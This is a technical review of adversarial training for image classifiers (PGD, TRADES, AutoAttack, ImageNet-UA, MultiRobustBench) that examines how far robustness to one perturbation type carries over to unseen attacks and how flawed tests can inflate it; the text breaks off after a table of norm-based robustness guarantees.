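# Adversarial Training with Extra Heads and Learned Attackers, and Whether Robustness Extends to Unseen Attacks

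## What are adversarial training and a threat model?

Adversarial training trains a neural network to give correct answers on inputs that someone has altered to make it fail. Before the network learns from a labelled example, a search program alters the example, within set limits, so that the network does badly on it. The network then learns from the altered version under the original label, whereas ordinary training uses the unaltered example. Researchers first developed the method for image classification, where most of the founding experiments date from 2017 to 2022. It makes a network much harder to fool with the attack used in training. It is less clear how much it helps against other attacks, and researchers have tried changing the method in the hope of wider protection.

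### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a network give a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would make a network give it a label of their choice. Changes that a person could hardly see made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label various photographs "ostrich".

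Random noise is far less harmful than adversarial perturbations. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset that they were barely readable, yet about half were still classified correctly. None of the adversarial digits were, although their distortion was about sixteen times smaller. Many adversarial examples also fooled networks other than the one they were made for, including some trained on entirely different images.

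*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers a simple explanation of why small input changes can fool a network. Much of a network's computation consists of multiplying input values by weights and adding up the results. If an attacker changes each of $n$ values by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights. For a small colour image with 3,072 values and $m = 0.1$, changing each value by only 0.03 raises the sum by about 9. Random changes of the same size have much less effect because they mostly cancel out.

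They used this reasoning to derive a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method. It computes how the network's loss (its measure of error) changes with each input value, then moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. One of their MNIST networks got 89.4% of the attacked digits wrong, while the same kind of network got 17.9% wrong after training on such digits.

### Threat models

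A threat model states which changes an attacker may make to an input and what the attacker knows about the network. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) adds the attacker's goal, which may be to cause any wrong label or a particular one. The paper points out that a claim of robustness without a threat model is either untestable or trivially false. An attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.

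Threat models differ in how much the attacker knows about the network. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the weights, and can therefore compute the network's gradients (the direction and rate at which the loss changes with each input value). A black-box attacker cannot see the network's internals, but may be able to send it queries, or may build adversarial examples on a different network and try them on the target. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also lists grey-box access, which is between the two, and no-box access, in which the attacker has no direct contact with the network. Researchers mostly test in the white-box setting because it permits the strongest attacks and because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once attackers learn the secret.

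The permitted changes usually come as a norm and a budget. An Lp norm measures the size of a perturbation, and the budget, written $\epsilon$, is the largest size that the threat model allows. Take an "image" of three values and a perturbation of (0.03, −0.04, 0):

- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change: 0.04.
- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length: $\sqrt{0.03^2 + 0.04^2} = 0.05$.
- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes: 0.07.

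The norms nearly agree for three values but differ widely on real images. Most of this research uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. Each pixel has three colour values, so an image has 3,072 values, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual L-infinity budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. If every value changes by that much, the perturbation has an L2 norm of 1.74 and an L1 norm of about 96. An L2 budget of 0.5, a common choice for the same images, rules out this perturbation but lets an attacker change a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times the L-infinity limit. Neither set of permitted changes contains the other, so training on one leaves out large parts of the other.

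Norms measure some image changes poorly. Shifting a pattern of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes sideways by one pixel flips every value between 0 and 1, the largest possible perturbation in all three norms, yet the pattern looks the same. Warping an image has a similar effect because it moves the picture's content. Recolouring applies one rule across the whole image, such as turning every red slightly orange, and can produce a large perturbation without making the object look like a different one. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) class rotations, translations and deformations as "unrestricted attacks" and set them aside to study bounded ones.

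That choice is typical, and Carlini and colleagues defend it, though they call norm-bounded threat models highly limited. They argue that a network that fails within a small norm budget will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too, but that success within the budget does not imply success outside it. They also ask attackers to stay within the defender's stated threat model. If a defender claims robustness up to an L2 norm of 1.5, a successful L-infinity attack outside that limit is worth knowing about but does not refute the claim.

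### The min-max objective and PGD

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training in the form that later work took over:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights, $L$ the loss and $S$ the set of permitted perturbations. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the perturbation in $S$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data. If the inner maximum were near zero for every image, no permitted attack could succeed.

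Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training relies on an approximation. The standard one is projected gradient descent, or PGD (a slightly odd name, as the attack climbs the loss). For an L-infinity budget of 8/255 it runs as follows:

1. Add a random number between −8/255 and 8/255 to every value of the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every value.
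3. Move each value by a fixed step, typically 2/255, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
4. Pull any value that now lies more than 8/255 from the original back to that limit, and any value outside the range from 0 to 1 back into it. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, usually ten times in all, and train on the result with the original label.

In symbols, one round is $x^{t+1} = \Pi_S\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_S$ is the projection. For an L2 budget, the projection instead shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is within the budget.

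Ten steps became a common choice, though not a universal one. Zhang and colleagues used ten steps of 0.007 with a budget of 0.031, and Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, used ten steps of 2/256. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps. Because each step requires another gradient computation, Zhang and colleagues estimate that adversarial training takes more than ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

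Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of images it classifies correctly under a stated attack within a stated budget. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 50.0% against seven-step PGD, or 45.8% against twenty steps. When the attacker worked from a separately trained copy of the network, robust accuracy under the seven-step attack rose to 64.2%. A robust accuracy figure therefore means little unless the attack is named, and even then it is only an upper limit, since a better search might find more errors.

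The case for training on PGD rests on an experiment in which Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times around each of several images. The runs ended at many different places with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. By contrast, networks trained on the one-step attack at large budgets learned to handle its narrow range of perturbations and had no robustness to PGD, even though both attacks drew on the same set $S$. The conjecture also covers only attacks inside $S$, so it gives no reason to expect protection against attacks outside it.

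### TRADES

More robust classifiers tend to have lower clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues give a toy example where points lie along a line and the correct label flips at every interval of length $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows every flip makes no errors on clean points, but an attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can push any point across a boundary, so the classifier gets every point wrong under attack. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong on half the points with or without an attack, so it has lower clean accuracy but higher robust accuracy.

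Their training method, TRADES, makes the balance adjustable. With $f(x)$ for the network's output on $x$, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\delta \in S} L\big(f(x), f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean images. The second penalises the difference between the clean and the attacked output, whatever the correct label may be, and so pushes the boundaries between classes away from the data. The weight $1/\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. On CIFAR-10, with a mid-sized network and twenty-step PGD as the test, Zhang and colleagues measured:

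| Weight $1/\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

A new method that raises robust accuracy by a few points may only have traded away some clean accuracy, so a fair comparison has to consider both.

### AutoAttack, union accuracy and gradient masking

Researchers often tested early defences with weak or badly tuned attacks. To address this, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set the step size automatically, each with a different loss. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search that uses no gradients.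 An image counts as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases it was lower by more than ten percentage points. Standard adversarial training held up fairly well. The network of Mądry and colleagues fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, and TRADES fell from 56.43% to 53.08%. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, and it became a common standard. All four of its attacks stay within one norm and one budget, so a good score doesn't show that a network resists other kinds of change.

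Researchers measure robustness to several attacks at once with union accuracy, the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly under every attack in a list. The list may mix norms or include warping. Union accuracy can be much lower than accuracy under any single attack. If a network correctly classifies 60% of images under an L-infinity attack and 60% under an L2 attack, its union accuracy is between 20% and 60%, depending on how many images both attacks fool it on.

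A network can also look robust because of gradient masking, where its gradients don't guide the attack to adversarial examples that still exist. Croce and Hein describe a CIFAR-10 network whose outputs were so large that the computed gradient was exactly zero for almost every pixel value. The network classified 79.67% of images correctly under a PGD attack with the usual loss, compared with 81.30% without an attack. Dividing the outputs by a constant restores the gradient without changing any prediction. Under the full AutoAttack, the network's robust accuracy was 40.22%.

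Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of those completely and one partially. They also listed warning signs of masked gradients: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, random search succeeds where gradients fail, a larger perturbation budget does not help the attacker, or an unlimited budget does not bring success on every image. After other researchers began to treat this list as a sufficient test, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that passing it proves little. Carlini and colleagues call for adaptive attacks, which the tester designs against the particular defence. Defences that use extra heads or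 trained attackers need the same scrutiny before a gain in robust accuracy is strong evidence of robustness.

### Extra heads, trained attackers and the open question

An auxiliary head is an extra output branch that shares layers with the main classifier. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, trained one to predict whether an image was rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Training adds the head's loss to the classifier's, so the shared layers have to serve both tasks. The hope is that this makes their features harder to attack.

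An attacker network is trained to produce perturbations that make a classifier err. In *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, Wang and Yu (2019) replaced PGD with an attacker network and trained it together with the classifier. PGD uses the classifier's gradients to search for a new perturbation for each image, whereas a trained attacker network can produce one in a single pass.

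Wang and Yu adapted the idea from the generative adversarial network (GAN), which *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced as a way of producing realistic data. A GAN consists of two networks. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a given image came from the real training data. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's ability to tell real images from generated ones and improving the generator's ability to fool it. In the ideal end state, the generated images match the real ones so well that the discriminator assigns every image a probability of one half. Wang and Yu's generator produces only a perturbation rather than a whole image, and an image classifier takes the discriminator's place.

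Every version of adversarial training described so far fixes the set $S$ in advance, but a real attacker chooses a perturbation after training and can go outside $S$. An unseen attack is one whose perturbation type or budget was not used in training, such as an L2 attack or a warp against a network trained on L-infinity perturbations. Athalye and colleagues noted in 2018 that training only on L-infinity examples gives limited robustness under other norms. How robust are adversarially trained networks to unseen attacks, and does adding an extra head or a trained attacker change that?

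## Does robustness to one kind of perturbation carry over to others?

Adversarial training usually makes a network more accurate under kinds of perturbation it wasn't trained on, but the gain tends to be much smaller than training on them directly would give. Training on one kind can even lower accuracy under others. The measured gain also depends a good deal on the test, and several gains that looked large shrank or vanished under stronger attacks.

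### Thirty-two attacks on one kind of network

The most direct way to measure transfer is to train a separate network on each attack and test every network under every attack. Kang, Sun and colleagues did this with 32 attacks of five types in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019). They trained ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

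Three of the attack types had L-infinity, L2 and L1 budgets, respectively. The JPEG attack converts an image into the frequency components that the JPEG format stores, changes each component by at most the budget, and converts the result back. The elastic attack warps the image by giving each pixel the colour of a nearby point, and smoothing makes neighbouring pixels move together. Each type had six or seven budgets, each double the one before. The L-infinity budgets went from 1 to 32 on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 255.

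Each attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong class. In training, the perturbation budget also varied randomly between zero and a maximum. Attacks ran for 10 steps in training and 50 in testing, except the elastic attack, which ran for 30 and 100. Kang and colleagues were not confident that even 100 steps were enough to optimize the elastic attack properly.

The hard part of such a comparison is choosing budgets. An elastic budget of 2 and an L2 budget of 600 have no common unit, so nobody can say directly which is the larger. Kang and colleagues proposed two rules for fixing the two ends of each attack's range:

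1. Training on the smallest budget should leave accuracy about as high as ordinary training does.
2. The largest budget should either cut accuracy substantially even for networks trained on that attack, or alter the images enough to confuse people.

Each range then runs from almost harmless to overwhelming. The rules don't fix how quickly difficulty grows in between, because doubling an elastic budget may add more or less difficulty than doubling an L2 budget. Kang and colleagues therefore kept only conclusions that would hold however the scale was stretched.

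Networks trained on elastic budgets of 4 or more generally became more accurate under elastic attacks of that size and less accurate under every other type of attack. This is a real conflict between perturbation types, because relabelling the budgets cannot turn a fall in accuracy into a rise. Testing each attack at only one budget could not have revealed it.

Kang and colleagues also compared L2 training at budgets from 300 to 4,800 with L-infinity training at budgets from 1 to 16. The L2-trained networks were slightly less accurate under L-infinity attacks and more accurate under all the others. Under the stronger half of the 32 attacks, a single network trained at the L2 budget of 4,800 matched or beat the L-infinity-trained networks, even when the L-infinity budget was chosen to suit each attack. They called this "some evidence" that L2 is the better choice for training, which seems a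 fair description of results from one architecture and one set of images. The finding mattered because most defences at the time trained on L-infinity perturbations.

### ImageNet-UA

Several of the same researchers then built a benchmark from attacks that look much less like the usual ones. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, a paper rewritten in 2023, present ImageNet-UA and 19 attacks, 18 of them new. Eight of these make up the benchmark's score. JPEG and elastic attacks are among them. The other six work as follows:

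- Wood overlays a pattern of concentric rings.
- Glitch greys the image, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colour channels within each bar.
- Kaleidoscope overlays coloured polygons.
- Pixel averages the colours within square blocks, as in a low-resolution picture.
- Snow adds snowflakes.
- Gabor covers parts of the image with a patterned noise.

In all eight attacks, a function $A(x, \delta)$ turns an image $x$ and a list of settings $\delta$ into an attacked image. For the snow attack, the settings are the intensities of the individual flakes. PGD searches for the settings that do the most damage. The budget limits the size of $\delta$, but the change to the pixels may be very large by any Lp norm.

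Defenders may not train on any of the test attacks. The score, UA2 (for "unforeseen adversarial accuracy"), is the plain average of a network's accuracy under the eight attacks, each at a fixed budget:

$$\mathrm{UA2} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{A} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \epsilon_A, f)$$

Each attack has low, medium and high budgets, and the headline figure uses the medium ones. Kaufmann and colleagues paid people to label the images to check that the attacked ones were still recognizable. The raters correctly labeled 95.4% of clean images and 91.2% of attacked ones. Their accuracy was unusually low on Glitch, at 80.2%, so some of a network's errors under that attack may occur because the attack has obscured what the image shows.

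For ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet dataset, they measured:

| Training | Budget | Clean accuracy | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 76.1% | 1.6% |
| L-infinity | 2/255 | 69.1% | 6.4% |
| L-infinity | 4/255 | 63.9% | 7.9% |
| L-infinity | 8/255 | 54.5% | 10.0% |
| L2 | 1 | 69.1% | 6.4% |
| L2 | 3 | 62.8% | 12.2% |
| L2 | 5 | 56.1% | 13.9% |

L2 and L-infinity training both give some robustness to attacks that look nothing like bounded noise, but the gain is small. The best of these networks lost 20 points of clean accuracy and still misclassified about 86% of the attacked images. At similar clean accuracy, L2 training does better than L-infinity training except at the smallest budgets, where the two tie.

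The scores for the separate attacks change that picture considerably. These are for the ordinary network and the two trained at the largest budgets:

| Attack | Ordinary | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% |
| Elastic | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| Wood | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Glitch | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Pixel | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% |
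| Snow | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Gabor | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

L2 training's lead comes entirely from the JPEG attack. Without that attack, the averages are 10.2% for L2 training and 10.4% for L-infinity training. Neither helps noticeably against kaleidoscope or Gabor perturbations. These results support only the claim that L2 training transfers much better than L-infinity training to JPEG perturbations and about equally well, on average, to the others listed.

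On CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues measured a UA2 of 45.8% after L2 training and 41.5% after L-infinity training. The gap nearly disappeared, at 51.2% and 51.5% respectively, when they trained with smaller budgets on a set of generated images a thousand times larger than CIFAR-10.

Some networks did well on ImageNet-UA without any adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a newer and bigger classifier, got every image wrong under an L-infinity PGD attack of 4/255, yet its UA2 was 19.2%, well above that of either adversarially trained ResNet-50. A vision transformer with L-infinity training reached 25.8%. Among adversarially trained networks, accuracy under Lp attacks and UA2 rise together, but a network can evidently have a fair UA2 even when its accuracy under an Lp attack is zero.

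### MultiRobustBench

An average like UA2 treats 20% accuracy as the same achievement under every attack. It may be close to the best that anyone can do against a hard attack and a dismal result against an easy one. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, corrected for this by comparing each network with a specialist. For every attack $P$, they trained three small ResNet-18 networks on that attack alone and took their mean accuracy under it, $\mathrm{acc}^*(P)$, as the standard. A network $h$ then gets a competitiveness ratio:

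$$\mathrm{CR}(h, P) = 100 \times \frac{\mathrm{acc}(h, P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}$$

If the specialist classifies 40% of attacked images correctly and the tested network classifies 30% correctly, the ratio is 75%. One ranking uses the average ratio across all attacks, and the other uses the lowest.

The benchmark uses CIFAR-10 and nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths, for 180 attacks in total. Six of the types are attacks under the three norms, elastic warping and two versions of the JPEG attack. The other three are a recolouring attack, a second warping attack called StAdv, and an attack that limits changes by LPIPS. LPIPS is a distance computed from the internal features of a trained network, and it matches human judgements of similarity better than Lp norms do. The strengths go well beyond those usually used in training. For example, the L2 attacks go up to 2.5, while the L2-trained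 networks were trained on perturbations of about 0.5. None of the 16 networks on the original leaderboard was trained on the full list of attacks.

The best average ratio, 67.76, came from a network trained on L1, L2 and L-infinity perturbations together, with additional training data (a later section compares such methods). A network trained with TRADES on L2 perturbations alone, with a million synthetic images added, was second at 65.44. By this measure, training on a single norm can work nearly as well as training on all three. The choice of attacks may inflate the second network's score, though, since two of the nine types are JPEG attacks, which L2 training handled so well in ImageNet-UA.

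The highest worst-case score among the 16 networks was 3.30. A specialist can't be right more than 100% of the time, so under at least one attack this network got at most 3.3% of images right, while guessing among ten classes would get 10%. The network with the best average was not among the top three for the worst case, so its lowest ratio was at most 2.47.

The networks did worst against warping attacks. The highest average ratio any network reached was 38.48 under elastic attacks and 50.35 under StAdv. Neither result came from one of the three networks with the best overall averages.

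Dai and colleagues then tested whether changes that help against a familiar attack also help against unfamiliar ones. They trained networks on LPIPS-bounded perturbations and varied one factor at a time. Longer training raised the average ratio but lowered the worst one, mainly because the networks became weaker against elastic attacks. Extra synthetic images raised the average and left the worst ratio about the same, but the weakest results under StAdv and recolouring fell. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 did better than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, although earlier work on single norms had found that larger networks are more robust. Kaufmann and colleagues found that larger networks did better on UA2, but they tested ConvNeXt-V2 networks with no adversarial training. Improvement against the training attack is therefore a poor predictor of improvement against other attacks.

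The MultiRobustBench leaderboard still has both rankings. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) introduces CAS, a method that adjusts how often it samples each attack as training proceeds. Compared with official leaderboard results, CAS had a higher average ratio on ResNet-18 and comparable ones on three other architectures, in several cases with much less computation. This comparison uses the average ratio, which is not the measure that showed the main weakness.

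### How a test can invent transfer

Any network is robust to a small enough perturbation. An L-infinity-trained network will resist very slight warps, but an ordinary network probably would too, so this result is weak evidence that robustness carries over. A poor choice of perturbation sizes can also hide robustness that does carry over. Kang and colleagues demonstrated this by deliberately deleting the small L1, elastic and JPEG budgets from their results, along with the large L-infinity and L2 ones. In the remaining results, L1 attacks looked stronger than L-infinity, L2 and JPEG attacks, and training on other perturbations seemed to give almost no protection against elastic warping. Both effects came purely from the deletions, and the full results show that training on the other types does help against weak elastic attacks.

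Weak attacks do more damage to a comparison, because they can reverse it. Kaufmann and colleagues ran their attacks with random settings as well as with the settings that PGD found:

| ResNet-50 training | Random settings | Optimised settings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 40.6% | 10.0% |
| L2, 5 | 43.2% | 13.9% |

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on randomly distorted images, as the middle column shows, but improves accuracy when an attacker searches for the distortions. The middle column alone would therefore wrongly suggest that adversarial training harms robustness to unseen perturbations in general.

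Making more random tries doesn't make up for the lack of gradients here. In another of their comparisons, random search with 1,000 tries per image left accuracy at 74.1%, while gradient-based search lowered it to 7.2%.

Even PGD can be too weak to reveal a model's weakness. DINOv2, a large network that learned its features from unlabelled images, has the top score on ImageNet-UA, 27.7%. It had no adversarial training, yet it kept 15.3% accuracy under L-infinity PGD at 4/255. When Kaufmann and colleagues switched to the first of AutoAttack's improved versions of PGD, its accuracy fell to 0.8%, and adding the second took it to zero. The same change in attacks lowered the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50's accuracy only from 38.9% to 33.8%.

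The PGD results had hinted at this. DINOv2 scored 16.7% at a budget of 2/255 and 14.4% at 8/255, so quadrupling the budget barely helped the attacker. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern as a warning sign of masked gradients. The eight UA2 attacks also rely on plain PGD, so DINOv2's 27.7% may be too high as well, and its first place needs to be tested with a stronger search before anyone relies on it.

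The third problem is that a plain average rises when the tester adds easy attacks to the list, even if the network hasn't changed. Union accuracy avoids this, but Dai and colleagues point out that it has its own bias. If the list includes an attack so strong that even the best possible network can only guess, union accuracy on ten classes stays below 10% for every network, which hides real differences under the other attacks. Dividing by a specialist's accuracy addresses both biases, but an average can still hide a collapse, as the gap between 67.76 and 3.30 shows.

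### A worked case: L1 attacks

Tests of robustness to L1 perturbations were flawed for years because of the geometry of these perturbations. An attacker with an L1 budget does best by changing a few values a lot. The usual L1 budget on CIFAR-10 is 12, which is enough to flip a dozen values from one extreme to the other. L-infinity training never includes changes that large to individual values, even though an ordinary L-infinity perturbation can reach an L1 norm of about 96.

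Each value must stay between 0 and 1, so the attacker's perturbation has to satisfy both this limit and the L1 budget. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) showed that the two established versions of PGD for L1 handled this combination badly. After each step, they first shrank the perturbation to fit the L1 budget and then clipped values to the permitted range, and this clipping left part of the budget unused.

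A case with two values makes the loss visible. Take the image (0.9, 0.5), a budget of 0.4, and a gradient step that proposes adding (1.0, 0.4):

- The older method shrinks this to (0.4, 0), because the L1 projection subtracts the same amount from every change and stops at zero. Since 0.9 can only rise to 1, the cut-off then leaves (0.1, 0). The attack has used a quarter of its budget.
- The exact projection applies both limits at once and gives (0.1, 0.3), which uses all of it.

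The clipping matters much less for the other norms, whose usual budgets are far smaller. L1 attacks make large changes to single values, so they constantly run into the limits. Croce and Hein proved that the approximate projection never lands farther from the original image than the exact one, and that under mild conditions it lands strictly closer. An attack that uses the approximate projection therefore has difficulty reaching whole regions of the permitted set. They gave an algorithm for the exact projection that takes essentially no longer than ordinary L1 projection.

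A second flaw was in how many values were changed at each step. Without the range limit, the best L1 step would put the entire budget on the single value with the largest gradient. Because of the limit, the best step instead pushes the values with the largest gradients to their extremes, one after another, until the budget runs out. For random images and a budget of 12, this changes about 25 values on average, but the right number depends on the image and the gradient. SLIDE, one of the older attacks, always changed 1% of the values, or about 31. Croce and Hein tried five percentages on 12 networks, and 1% was the best choice for all but four.

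Their replacement, L1-APGD, uses the exact projection and adapts how many values it changes at once, starting with many and narrowing to fewer. It also spends the first 60% of its steps inside larger budgets, three times and then twice the real one, before moving to the real budget from a promising position. In their comparison on two networks, a version without the larger budgets did better in 25 steps than the older attacks did in 100. Croce and Hein combined L1-APGD with two other attacks into an L1 version of AutoAttack.

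In 2019, Kang and colleagues had avoided the projection problem by using the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which needs no projection. They chose it because they considered the exact projection too complicated. At each step, the algorithm finds the permitted image that would raise the loss most if the gradient were the same everywhere, and moves part of the way toward it. So their finding that L2 training protects better than L-infinity training against L1 attacks does not depend on the faulty projection.

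Croce and Hein ran old and new attacks on several networks, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and a budget of 12. The L-infinity networks below come from Engstrom and colleagues, Carmon and colleagues, and Xu and Yang. Engstrom and colleagues also trained the L2 network, and Croce and Hein trained the L1 network themselves. The Pointwise Attack is a black-box method that tries to change as few values as possible, and earlier researchers had also used it to test L1 robustness.

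| Network | Trained on | Clean accuracy | Pointwise | SLIDE, 100 steps | L1 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom | L-infinity | 88.7% | 57.6% | 14.2% | 4.9% |
| Carmon | L-infinity | 90.3% | 60.8% | 19.7% | 8.3% |
| Xu and Yang | L-infinity | 83.8% | 57.0% | 18.2% | 7.6% |
| Engstrom | L2 | 91.5% | 71.7% | 35.1% | 26.9% |
| Croce and Hein | L1 | 87.1% | 79.7% | 66.6% | 60.3% |

Under the Pointwise Attack, L-infinity training appears to carry over to L1 very well. The first network keeps about two thirds of its clean accuracy under that attack, but only about one eighteenth under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is allowed more computation, which explains some of the difference between the last two columns, but far from all of it. Even when both attacks used 100 steps, SLIDE reduced the first network's accuracy to 14.2% and L1-APGD reduced it to 8.0%.

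The choice of budget matters too. At a budget of 8, the same network scores 16.0% under AutoAttack.

Robustness transfers better from L2 to L1. Under L1 attacks, the L2-trained network reaches about 45% of the L1-trained network's accuracy, while the L-infinity-trained network reaches about 8%. These figures are rough because the architectures differ. The gap is larger on ImageNet with an L1 budget of 60, where AutoAttack reduced an L2-trained network's accuracy from 56.6% on clean images to 40.5%, and an L-infinity-trained network's from 61.9% to 4.4%. The L2 result looks like real transfer, because the same budget was large enough to eliminate nearly all of the L-infinity-trained network's accuracy.

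The published L1 accuracies were higher than these results. Xu and Yang had reported 59.63%, against the 7.6% in the table. Kim and colleagues had reported 81.18% for another L-infinity defence, but Croce and Hein measured 15.1% on a copy they had to retrain because the original was unavailable. Networks trained on L1 perturbations along with the other two norms lost far less, between about three and seven points.

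Another network in the study had heavily masked gradients. Its accuracy was 78.9% under a gradient-based attack, close to its clean accuracy of 79.4%, but fell to 20.2% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It would have looked like the most L1-robust of all the networks if only the gradient-based attack had been used.

A weak attack also spoils training. When Croce and Hein trained a network on ten-step SLIDE perturbations, it stayed accurate under SLIDE, but partway through training its accuracy under L1-APGD suddenly fell almost to zero. They tentatively suggest that SLIDE's perturbations all change a similar number of values, so the network learns to handle that pattern and little else. Robustness therefore failed to carry over between two attacks with the same norm and budget. A low score under L1 attacks after "L1 training" can result from a poor training attack, so it is weak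 evidence about L1 robustness itself.

### What a sound transfer test reports

- The perturbation types and budgets used in training, so that readers can tell which test attacks are unseen.
- Accuracy under each attack at several budgets, from nearly harmless up to one that defeats even networks trained on that attack.
- Clean accuracy, and the results of an ordinarily trained network of the same design under the same attacks.
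- The accuracy of a network trained directly on each test attack, as a standard for what is achievable.
- The number of steps and restarts, with at least one attack that uses no gradients and, for L1, an exact treatment of the pixel limits.
- The worst single result and the union accuracy beside any average.
- For warps, recolouring and overlays, a check that people still recognise the images.

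## Why does robustness carry over in some cases and not in others?

Robustness carries over partly because perturbation budgets overlap. A network that is robust within one budget is also robust to any perturbations that a second budget shares with it. For the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, this overlap guarantees very little transfer, much less than experiments find. The rest depends on how close to linear the network is around an image, which features of the image it relies on, and how far those features move when the image changes.

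### What one norm guarantees about another

For a perturbation $\delta$ of $d$ values, the three norms satisfy

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_1, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_2, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty .$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55.

Suppose a network classifies an image correctly under every L-infinity perturbation up to 8/255, or about 0.031. These perturbations fill a cube around the image. An L2 perturbation of length 0.031 can't leave the cube, even if the attacker concentrates it on one pixel value, but a slightly longer one can. Robustness within the cube therefore guarantees L2 robustness only up to 0.031, a sixteenth of the usual budget of 0.5. The cube's corners are at an L2 distance of 1.74, but the guarantee depends on the distance to the nearest face.

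Whether an L2 attack leaves the cube depends on how the attacker distributes the change across the image. An L2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over the image moves each value by about 2.3/255, which is well inside the cube. Applied to a single value, the same change moves it by 127.5/255, which is far outside. The attacker can change at most 254 of the 3,072 values by 8/255 at once.

The same inequalities give the guaranteed radius for each pair of norms:

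| Robust to | Guaranteed L-infinity | Guaranteed L2 | Guaranteed L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| L2, 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L1, 12 | 1.0/255 | 0.217 | 12 |

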